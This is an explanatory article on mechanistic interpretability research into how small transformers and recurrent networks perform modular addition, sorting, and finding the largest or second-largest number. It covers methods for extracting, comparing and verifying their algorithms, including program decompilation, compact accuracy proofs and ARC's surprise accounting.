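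In networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had just one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers. But even the small final part of a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working circuits.

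Some of this variety may come from describing neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The same neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The tasks also have only four possible inputs (apart from small amounts of noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail.

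The problem also affects transformers. In 2023, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied transformers that match brackets. They proved that the attention pattern in one layer can be almost random while the network still does the task, and they found very different patterns in networks trained in the ordinary way. The patterns alone could mislead an analyst who expects attention to link each closing bracket to its opening bracket.

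### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva's tool doesn't require choosing one description. It is based on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, the researchers make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network. Two networks count as close if a linear map can turn each network's activations into the other's.

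If A and B use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a similarity score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. On a task in which language models name the person who receives something, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

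Someone still has to identify the circuit before using the tool, so that the variants change only irrelevant parts. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that more than one circuit may qualify.

### How should a tool be graded?

One policy is to accept any account equivalent to the true one, but then we must define equivalence. If giving the same answers is enough, the clock, the pizza and the textbook method of subtracting p are all right for every network that adds correctly. If we use McCracken and colleagues' approximate theorem instead, the textbook method fails. But a tool that reports a clock in the constant-attention network still gets full marks, even though the clock formula leaves a quarter of the variation in that network's scores unexplained once only one circle is left.

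Sun and Toneva's definition of closeness is stricter. No linear map can turn a pizza's midpoints into a clock's points, because that requires multiplication, so an ideal clock and an ideal pizza would differ at this stage. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues published might still count as similar, since both form discs in the first layer.

Graders could instead fix the level of detail before running the tool. If they ask only which frequencies the network uses, a tool could get full marks without distinguishing clocks from pizzas. They could also ask whether the network has already computed a wave in a + b before the MLP layer, which an ideal clock has and a pizza hasn't. Fixing the question in advance stops the tool's developers from switching to a vaguer description after the tool fails. But this works only if someone knows the answer at that level of detail, and Zhong and colleagues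 disagree with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues about the answer for networks with ordinary attention.

The remaining choice is to grade explanations by their predictions. Méloux and colleagues note that we could stop looking for a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation help us predict and control the network. New inputs don't help much to distinguish clocks from pizzas, because a well-trained network of either kind answers all 3,481 pairs correctly when p = 59 and has no embedding for larger numbers. But the two accounts predict different scores, and different effects when only one circle is left. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment with one circle, accuracy varied with a − b in one kind of network but not the other, as the accounts predicted.

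In the same experiment, the scores of the ordinary-attention network varied with a + b when one circle was left, which neither formula predicts. Under this policy, the clock account would lose marks for that but keep the marks for its correct predictions, and the graders would not have to decide whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They would still have to choose interventions for which the accounts make different predictions. Removing every circle, for example, would not help, because both accounts correctly predict that it would ruin both networks.

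## What do networks do when they learn to sort, and can a tool extract the program?

Modular addition always takes two numbers, but a list to be sorted can have any length. A network can sort lists of one length perfectly and fail on longer ones, so its errors depend on the algorithm it has learned.

Textbook sorting methods compare two numbers at a time. Merge sort, for instance, divides [10, 15, 4, 9] into the halves [10, 15] and [4, 9] and sorts each half. It then repeatedly compares the first numbers left in the two halves and takes the smaller, which gives [4, 9, 10, 15]. For n numbers this takes about n log₂ n comparisons, and no method that relies on pairwise comparisons can do much better in general. The intermediate results are partly sorted lists.

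A transformer that writes its answer one number at a time can do something simpler. At each step, it looks up the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. Attention suits this task because it scores every number in the list against the current one anyway. Suppose the score falls by 0.5 for every unit by which a number exceeds the current one, and numbers that aren't larger get no weight. The attention weights are then:

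| Last number written | 4 | 9 | 10 | 15 | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

This lookup needs about n² scores, or a million for 1,000 numbers. It has no swaps or merges, so the intermediate steps of textbook algorithms are the wrong ones to look for, as with modular addition.

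The lookup skips repeated numbers, so researchers usually train on lists without repeats. It also has trouble separating numbers that are close together, such as 9 and 10 in the second row. A steeper score would help, but the scores would then have to span a wider range.

### One layer, two heads

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layer to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. From the weights, they calculated two tables for each attention head. One gives the attention score between each current number and each candidate, and the other gives how attending to each number affects the output. Together, the tables showed that attention favoured numbers slightly larger than the current one, and that attending to a number made the network more likely to output it.

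In a network with two heads, the heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training the ranges separated, so that one head copied the numbers in some stretches of the vocabulary (the set of allowed numbers) and the other copied the rest. The split made the network simpler, as measured by the breadth of the region of low loss around its weights. The split also happened without weight decay, which researchers often credit with pushing networks towards simple solutions.

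The training data affected what each head learned to do. In the original lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. Urdshals and Urdshals reduced this average to 2.2 by removing many lists with wide gaps. The heads again split the vocabulary at first, but one head's share gradually shrank until the other copied every number. The head that had stopped copying then began to attend to the same numbers and lower their output scores, a pattern called copy suppression that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

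Replacing the copy-suppressing head's output with its average did not change accuracy and raised the loss slightly. Someone judging the ablation by accuracy alone would therefore have concluded that the head was irrelevant. The head made the network slightly more confident, whereas one explanation of the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 is that they reduce overconfidence. A tool that labelled both kinds of head "copy suppression" would be right about the pattern but could mislead a user about its purpose.

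Among networks that split the vocabulary, smaller gaps between numbers in the data led each head to cover a shorter stretch. This makes sense because scores can fall more steeply within a short stretch, which helps separate close numbers. The average slope multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant as the gap varied about tenfold. All these networks use the same lookup, so a tool should give the same answer for all of them if it reports the algorithm, but different answers if it reports what each head does.

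### Two solutions with different failures

One layer is enough to sort, so a two-layer network can do it in more than one way. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and no information about position, mostly on lists of 16 different numbers. The networks learned to sort new lists of 16 perfectly, but in two different ways.

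Gatmiry and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network by removing the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted every list, others got almost none right, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers call the first kind single-stage and the second two-stage. Removing the first attention layer ruined sorting in both kinds. Only the two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

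The random starting weights determine which solution a network learns. With numbers from 1 to 128 and starting weights of the same typical size (0.01) in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage networks. All of the networks were two-stage when the size was raised to 0.013 in the second layer, and none were when it was raised to 0.012 in the first layer instead. This may be because the layer with larger weights receives larger adjustments early in training. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, there is little pressure to use the second.

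The task and the network's width also affect the number of stages. Nearly all seeds gave single-stage networks when the vocabulary had 64 numbers, and most gave two-stage networks when it had 512. With a vocabulary of 256, all networks with 32-dimensional vectors were two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional vectors were. Networks seem to use the second layer when the task is hard for their width.

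### Why longer lists cause trouble

Longer lists have smaller gaps. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 128, this is 7.6 when K = 16 and about 2 when K = 64. When K = 128, the list contains every number, so all the gaps are 1.

Single-stage networks handle small gaps between numbers badly. They seemed perfect on random lists but failed on lists of consecutive numbers, even at the length used in training. About one random list in 10¹⁸ contains 16 consecutive numbers from 1 to 128, and training used about 250 million lists, so training almost certainly never included one. Ordinary testing at the same length would miss the problem for the same reason. The textbook algorithms don't have this weakness, and a researcher who knew only that the network "looks up the next number" might not expect it.

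The attention weights suggest a reason for the failure. In single-stage networks, attention spreads over the next number and several larger ones, and the later layers seem to select among them. At the training length, about 3.6 entries received a weight above 0.04 in single-stage networks, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. At eight times that length, the count was 8.7 in single-stage networks and 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks.

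Two-stage networks divide the work by the size of the gap between the current number and the next. Without the second attention layer, most of them still gave the right answer when the gap was 1. In the example the researchers show in detail, accuracy without that layer was only about 70% at a gap of 10 and near zero at a gap of 50.

Gatmiry and colleagues also tested this division by forcing the attention in 23 two-stage networks on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512. In one intervention, they made the first layer attend to a chosen number but let the change reach the output only along paths that bypass the second layer's attention. In the other, they made the second layer attend to a chosen number. An intervention succeeded if the network then output the chosen number.

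At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between networks, and both interventions worked on the same input about 20% of the time. By a gap of 20, forcing the first layer almost never worked, while forcing the second nearly always did. The second layer therefore controls the answer at large gaps, and both layers share control at small ones.

The first layer may also help the second by narrowing its search. When the current number was 250 and the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the two. That number rose with the forced one until it levelled off at about 300. The researchers interpret the first layer's signal as an upper limit on the next number. The intervention shows that this signal affects the second layer's attention, but not how much it contributes to success on longer lists.

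Networks don't need two stages for that success. When the researchers gave each layer two heads, every network they tested sorted longer lists correctly, including networks with only one layer. The length of the training lists also matters. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers from 1 to 256 sorted consecutive numbers perfectly, while two-stage networks trained on very short lists varied in how well they handled longer ones.

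The pattern reverses when the task is to find the smallest number in a list. Here Gatmiry and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 4,096 and allowed repeats. Single-stage networks did better on longer lists, because two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists grow. Two-stage networks did better on some lists with repeats. Suppose the minimum has attention score s₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score s₂. The minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

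e^(s₁) > n × e^(s₂), or s₁ − s₂ > ln n.

The network therefore needs a larger difference in scores when there are more copies, and the researchers suggest that a second layer may help produce it.

A third task was making change by repeatedly choosing the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins. The ablation test therefore shows which kind of solution a network uses, but not whether that solution will work on longer inputs. To predict that, researchers need to know which inputs each solution gets wrong and how often those inputs occur.

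### Agents that can only swap neighbours

A network may look more like a textbook algorithm if it can only sort the textbook way. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort lists of six or eight numbers by swapping neighbouring numbers. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the networks when the list was in order. Bubble sort uses the same swaps, going through a list from left to right and exchanging any neighbours that are in the wrong order.

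They report two patterns in the successful networks. First, the final position's attention scores, in the last row, roughly followed the order of the numbers. In wide enough networks, these scores put 87% of pairs in the right order for lists of six and 78% for lists of eight, compared with 50% by chance. Second, the networks tended to swap the neighbours whose scores differed most. This rule predicted 76–77% of the swaps, and the swapped pair had one of the two largest differences more than 90% of the time.

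This evidence is weaker than it looks. Any swap that puts two neighbours in the right order brings the list closer to being sorted, and there are often only a few such swaps. If the scores ranked the six numbers perfectly, a network that chose at random among the correct swaps would match the rule 45% of the time and pick one of the two largest differences 82% of the time. The networks did better than that, but the figure of more than 90% adds little evidence.

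Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention scores changes the swaps. Many networks also made only correct swaps even though their scores put some pairs in the wrong order, so the scores alone can't explain their success. For lists of six, accuracy levelled off when the network's vectors had about six numbers, but the two patterns kept getting stronger until the vectors had about 30. Networks with shorter vectors may use a different method, or the same method in a form these measurements don't detect.

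The proposed rule also differs from bubble sort, which does not search for the largest difference. The swaps come from the researchers' choice of task, so they aren't evidence that a network would discover bubble sort on its own.

### From recurrent networks to Python

A rule that predicts three-quarters of a network's moves is too inaccurate to replace the network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a tool that tries to automatically write a Python program that can.

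MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that can learn a task, then simplifies the network's weights without changing what it computes. It then looks for a pattern in the hidden states. For a network that adds two binary numbers, the states from many inputs formed four tight clusters, enough to store two bits. One bit was the next digit of the answer and the other was the carry, as in the textbook method.

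Other networks store whole numbers as points on a regular grid. If a hidden value can be 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the values differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then makes a table of the next state for each combination of state and input, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop that reads the input one item at a time.

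Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of whole numbers or bits. It produced a fully accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

The benchmark excluded every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score applies only to networks that already give the right answers. The search for the smallest network also favours tidy solutions, which a larger network might not have. A task counted as solved if the extracted program gave the right answers, although its steps at least come from the network's hidden states.

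### Decompiling transformers

Tracr turns a RASP program into a transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) attempt the reverse for transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the whole network as a long program in a version of RASP, then remove every part the program doesn't need.

The rewriting relies on the fact that contributions to the residual stream add up. The starting vector at a position is Et + Pp, where t and p are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token (here, a number or symbol) and its position. The matrices E and P turn these lists into vectors. An attention head scores position j from position i as

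(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ),

where Q and K are its query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is

tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tⱼ.

The matrix in brackets is a table with a row for every current token and a column for every token the head could attend to. It is the same kind of table that Urdshals and Urdshals examined, and a person can read it directly. The other three terms give tables that involve positions. Repeating the process for every path through the network gives a program with exactly the same outputs as the network.

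Most transformers contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector according to how spread out its numbers are. The method replaces this step with a fixed scaling, and the result is exact only if the replacement leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In practice, the behaviour has to stay only nearly the same.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. Because the program can be this long, Huang and colleagues remove large groups of lines before writing out the details. They then prune with trained switches on the connections, much as subnetwork probing does, and replace each removed activation with a constant. For the most frequent letter task, this leaves three lines for each network.

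The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and MLP functions with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". A program passes if it matches the network's predictions at every output position on at least 90% of inputs. The test includes inputs up to 150 items long, three times the maximum training length. If several programs pass, the researchers keep the shortest.

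### The sorting program

For a one-layer network that sorts numbers, the method extracted a five-line program:

1. Score every number in the list with a table that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one.
2. Combine the numbers in proportion to their attention weights.
3. Apply a function that keeps the largest entry and discards the rest.
4. Use the result as the output scores.
5. Turn the scores into probabilities.

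For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, when the current number is 9, the first line gives the most attention to 10. The second line's output still includes some of 15, and the third line removes it. When the current number is 15, no number in the list is larger, so attention spreads out and the third line produces the marker that ends the list.

The program matched the network on 95% of lists, and on 90% after the final simplification. But the network sorted about 98% of lists in the training range correctly, and essentially all the longer ones, so Python's built-in sort would match it more often than the extracted program does. The match alone is therefore weak evidence that the program describes how the network sorts. The better evidence is that the program's tables come from the network's weights, and that removing everything else changed few of the answers.

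The program isn't fully symbolic either, because its third line is still a function taken from the network. Huang and colleagues worked out what the function does from examples of its inputs and outputs. Across all the programs they published, library operations replaced only 19% of the MLP functions and about a third of the tables.

The sorting result, however, was stable across ten networks trained with different seeds. All ten sorted longer lists and gave programs that passed. Pruning kept the same connections in all of them, and the corresponding tables had an average correlation of 0.96.

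These ten networks had one layer and one head, yet they succeeded on longer lists, while the single-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues failed. The training data may explain the difference, because lists of up to 50 numbers from a vocabulary of 150 contain far more small gaps than lists of 16 numbers out of 128. The ten networks also had wider vectors, which may have helped.

### Does a failed extraction reveal the network or the tool?

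Huang and colleagues applied their method to 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying, and to 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the languages, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For each task, the table gives the results for the network that did best on longer inputs.

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
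|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers expected this pattern because earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. They argue that if a network fails on longer inputs, it probably contains no such program, so the failure to extract one is a finding about the network.

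The five failures on languages where the networks worked on longer inputs suggest a problem with the tool instead. Replacing layer normalisation with a fixed scaling changed those networks' outputs too much. One of the five languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so depth three is unlikely to require a different kind of algorithm.

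The choice of test inputs also matters. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on much longer inputs. When they required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile three of the six. The method had failed on these three because it also had to reproduce their behaviour on inputs the networks couldn't handle. For the other three, the simplified networks still almost never matched the originals. This is better evidence that their computation is complicated, although the fixed scaling could again be responsible.

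The link with generalisation is also weaker when the researchers vary the seed. One task is to find the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. Two of the ten networks gave programs that passed, but none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. Another task is to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. All ten networks generalised, but only seven gave programs that passed.

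A network that fails on longer inputs can still use an understandable method. The single-stage sorters look up the next number and make mistakes when numbers are too close together. Their attention follows a simple rule, even if the later layers that choose among the candidates are harder to describe. People who want to predict a network's mistakes need a tool that works on such networks, and a program that matches the network only at the training lengths does not explain its errors on longer inputs.

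Networks trained to follow a known program, like those in InterpBench, could help distinguish between the two explanations. Each of these networks has a short program by design, so if a decompiler found none, the failure would probably be due to the decompiler.

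## How complete can an explanation be for a network that finds the largest or second-largest number?

The five-line sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted describes the network's general method, but it doesn't explain why the network sorted about 98% of lists correctly, rather than 90% or all of them. Some researchers think a complete explanation should let us work out from the weights how often the network is right. They have tried to do this for two easy tasks: finding the largest number in a list and finding the second largest.

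### Proving that a network is accurate

The textbook way to find the largest number in a list is to go through it once and keep the largest number so far. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Across 151 seeds, the networks were right on an average of 99.92% of lists.

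The attention head in these networks gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output, rather than keeping a running maximum. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the list 40, 42, 12, 41, the attention weights are about 0.06, 0.73, 0.00 and 0.21. Even if the other three numbers were all 41, the 42 would get 53% of the attention. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

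Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy, an approach that Wu and colleagues later applied to their card-shuffling networks. Each proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever its weights. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular network to get the bound. A good proof is short (the calculation takes few operations) and tight (the bound is close to the true accuracy).

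The longest proof involves running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, which requires no understanding of the weights. A shorter proof involves at most three different numbers at a time. To cover the list 5, 20, 42, 9, for example, it uses lists such as 5, 5, 42, 9 and 20, 20, 42, 9 in their least favourable order. If the network outputs 42 for all of these simpler lists, it must also output 42 for the original, because attention takes a weighted average.

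The shortest proofs handle only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest. For example, the last number in the list has a small direct effect on the output scores. The proof uses the most harmful effect that any last number could have, rather than checking the effect alongside every possible maximum.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
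| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick in the last row avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of the network each add to a score by an amount that depends on the largest number. When that number is 30, the first part adds 0 and the second adds 10. When it is 50, they add 10 and 0 respectively. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. The trick is to calculate the second part's average contribution for each value of the largest number and add it to the first part's contribution before taking the minimum, which gives the correct total of 10.

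Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the two-number proof, and tested the approach on another 604 networks for other list lengths. They measured how much understanding a proof used by counting the quantities it left to be filled in by observation. The longest proof left about a billion, the three-number proof left 16,000, and the shortest ones left 4,000 to 8,000, so shorter proofs used more understanding.

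Many of the short proofs assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size. Networks trained from some seeds fitted this assumption better than others, and those networks tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the kind of proof where this trend was clearest, the fit explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and approximating the finished table by its strongest pattern causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. If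 so, the problem would be worse in networks with more layers.

### Estimates without guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped fund this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate because nobody has found a pattern that would change it. Similarly, a "heuristic explanation" treats a network's parts as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection. The resulting best estimate may change when someone finds more structure.

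Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied this idea to a similar transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. The method tracks each quantity through the network as ten typical values, one for each tenth of its distribution. When the network combines two quantities, the method usually treats them as independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of values and groups the results into ten new values.

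The network gave the right answer an average probability of 99.990%, and the method estimated 99.992%. This close match is weak evidence for the method, because a guess of 100% would have been wrong by only 0.01 percentage points. A harder test used 100 copies of the network, made less accurate by adding random noise to their weights. The method's estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

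### Two ways to score an estimate

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC regards an explanation of such a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, deduced from the network's structure.

The alternative is to test the network on random inputs. If it passes 100 tests in a row, we would normally conclude that it is nearly always right. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that a mechanistic estimate can include those 100 results but can't extend them to other inputs without a reason based on the network's structure.

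ARC's first measure compares the two approaches by their squared error for a given amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

p(1 − p)/N.

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 1,000 tests typically gives an error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 tests give about 0.07. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the error over several seeds or over noisy copies of the network. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it is given suitable information about the network's structure.

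The second measure, surprise accounting, asks how much remains unexplained. It measures surprise in bits, so that an event with probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits and a correctly called coin toss counts as one. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND gate, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits.

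The full explanation is that the last gate joins two halves of the circuit, and one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits (one for the last gate, 15 for the arrangement of the NOT gates and seven for the other gates) and leaves no remaining surprise.

For a trained network, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also in bits. If the total is no larger than that amount, ARC calls the explanation a full understanding. Even a lookup table can qualify if no other explanation has a lower total.

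### A network with ten weights

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network updates its hidden state h by the rule

new h = ReLU(Wh + ux),

where x is the latest number, and W and u contain the recurrent and input weights. After the last number, a matrix of output weights turns h into a score for each position. The numbers are random draws from a bell curve around zero.

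The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is the smaller one. The network has two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights, and it gives the wrong answer for about one in 13,000 lists.

ARC's analysis also led to a handmade version that is always right. After reading both numbers, its neurons hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).

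For the list 3, 5, these values are 2 and 0. The output weights turn them into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly selects the 3.

The trained network does almost the same thing. After a rescaling that leaves its outputs unchanged, its neurons hold the following values when x₀ is positive:

max(0, x₁ − px₀) and max(0, rx₀ − x₁).

Here p is between 0 and 1, and r is at least 1. Let D be the score of the second position minus the score of the first, so that D should be positive when x₁ is smaller than x₀. There are three cases:

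1. If x₁ is less than px₀, only the second neuron is active. D is a positive multiple of rx₀ − x₁, so it is positive and the answer is right.
2. If x₁ is greater than rx₀, only the first neuron is active. D is a negative multiple of x₁ − px₀, so it is negative and the answer is again right.
3. If x₁ is between px₀ and rx₀, both neurons are active, and D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for two positive coefficients a₀ and a₁. This always has the right sign only if the coefficients are equal.

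There are three similar cases when x₀ is negative. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin, and D follows a different linear formula in each.

In the two middle wedges, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line with a slope slightly different from 1, and it is wrong for pairs between that line and the line x₁ = x₀. The angle between two lines near 45° is about half the difference in their slopes, or 1/4,096 of a radian here. There is one such sliver for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Since every direction from the origin is equally likely, the error rate is

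(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of tests to be as precise.

ARC's tally of the surprise is:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
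| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the two middle wedges | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. The tally is approximate. The formulas for the first two cases show that the comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so 36 bits would be enough.

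### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every linear piece separately is already too crude for this network, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For longer lists, the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

ARC therefore used approximate symmetries between the pieces to handle many at once. The resulting accuracy estimates roughly matched those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version with 99.99% accuracy.

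The network that ARC has not managed to explain has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

The textbook algorithm for this task goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest and second-largest numbers and their positions. For the list 6, 8, 5, 7, after two numbers the largest is 8 and the second-largest is 6. The 5 changes nothing. The 7 then replaces the 6 as the second-largest, so the answer is the fourth position. Someone who knew this algorithm would look for the second-largest number so far in the network's hidden state.

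ARC instead found "leave-one-out maxima", each of which is the largest number in the list when one number is left out. For the list 6, 8, 5, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 8, 7, 8 and 8.

The calculation starts with a pair of neurons, numbers 2 and 4, that together hold the largest number so far. At each step they follow approximately these rules:

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

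Neuron 2 therefore holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Two more neurons use these values:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

With these rules, the list gives:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

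Neuron 7 shows how far the latest number is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the second most recent number. For example, when the latest number is 5 and the one before it is 8, neuron 6 leaves out the 8, so the largest remaining number is 6 and the difference is 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent number in the same way.

ARC extended this pattern to build a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade network.

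The textbook algorithm's runner-up can be computed from the leave-one-out maxima. Each maximum is the largest number in the list, except when that number is the one left out, which gives the runner-up. A linear probe could therefore recover the runner-up by adding the ten maxima and subtracting nine times the largest number, even if the network never stored the runner-up separately. For the list of four numbers above, the calculation is 8 + 7 + 8 + 8 − 3 × 8 = 7. But these maxima don't show where the runner-up is in the list, which is what the network has to output.

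ARC's account covers five of the 16 neurons. The other 11 mostly have dense connections that are harder to read. The rules above are also approximations, and their errors matter more in neurons that depend on several others, much as small errors built up in the proofs of Gross and colleagues. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of this network's accuracy and has challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling. It says that success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough.

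### Attempts on the challenge

One reply to ARC's post analysed neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. It reported that a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far matched the neurons' recurrent activity with an R² of 0.992 overall and about 0.95 on some subsets. The weights depended on how long ago the largest number had appeared.

This seems to support the textbook algorithm, but leave-one-out maxima would produce the same pattern. A neuron that tracks the maximum of every number except the one from two steps ago will match the second-largest number when the excluded number is the largest, and the largest number otherwise. We therefore can't tell from the fit which quantities the network stores. The commenter also did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

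In Martin Keane's analysis of how the network might work, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

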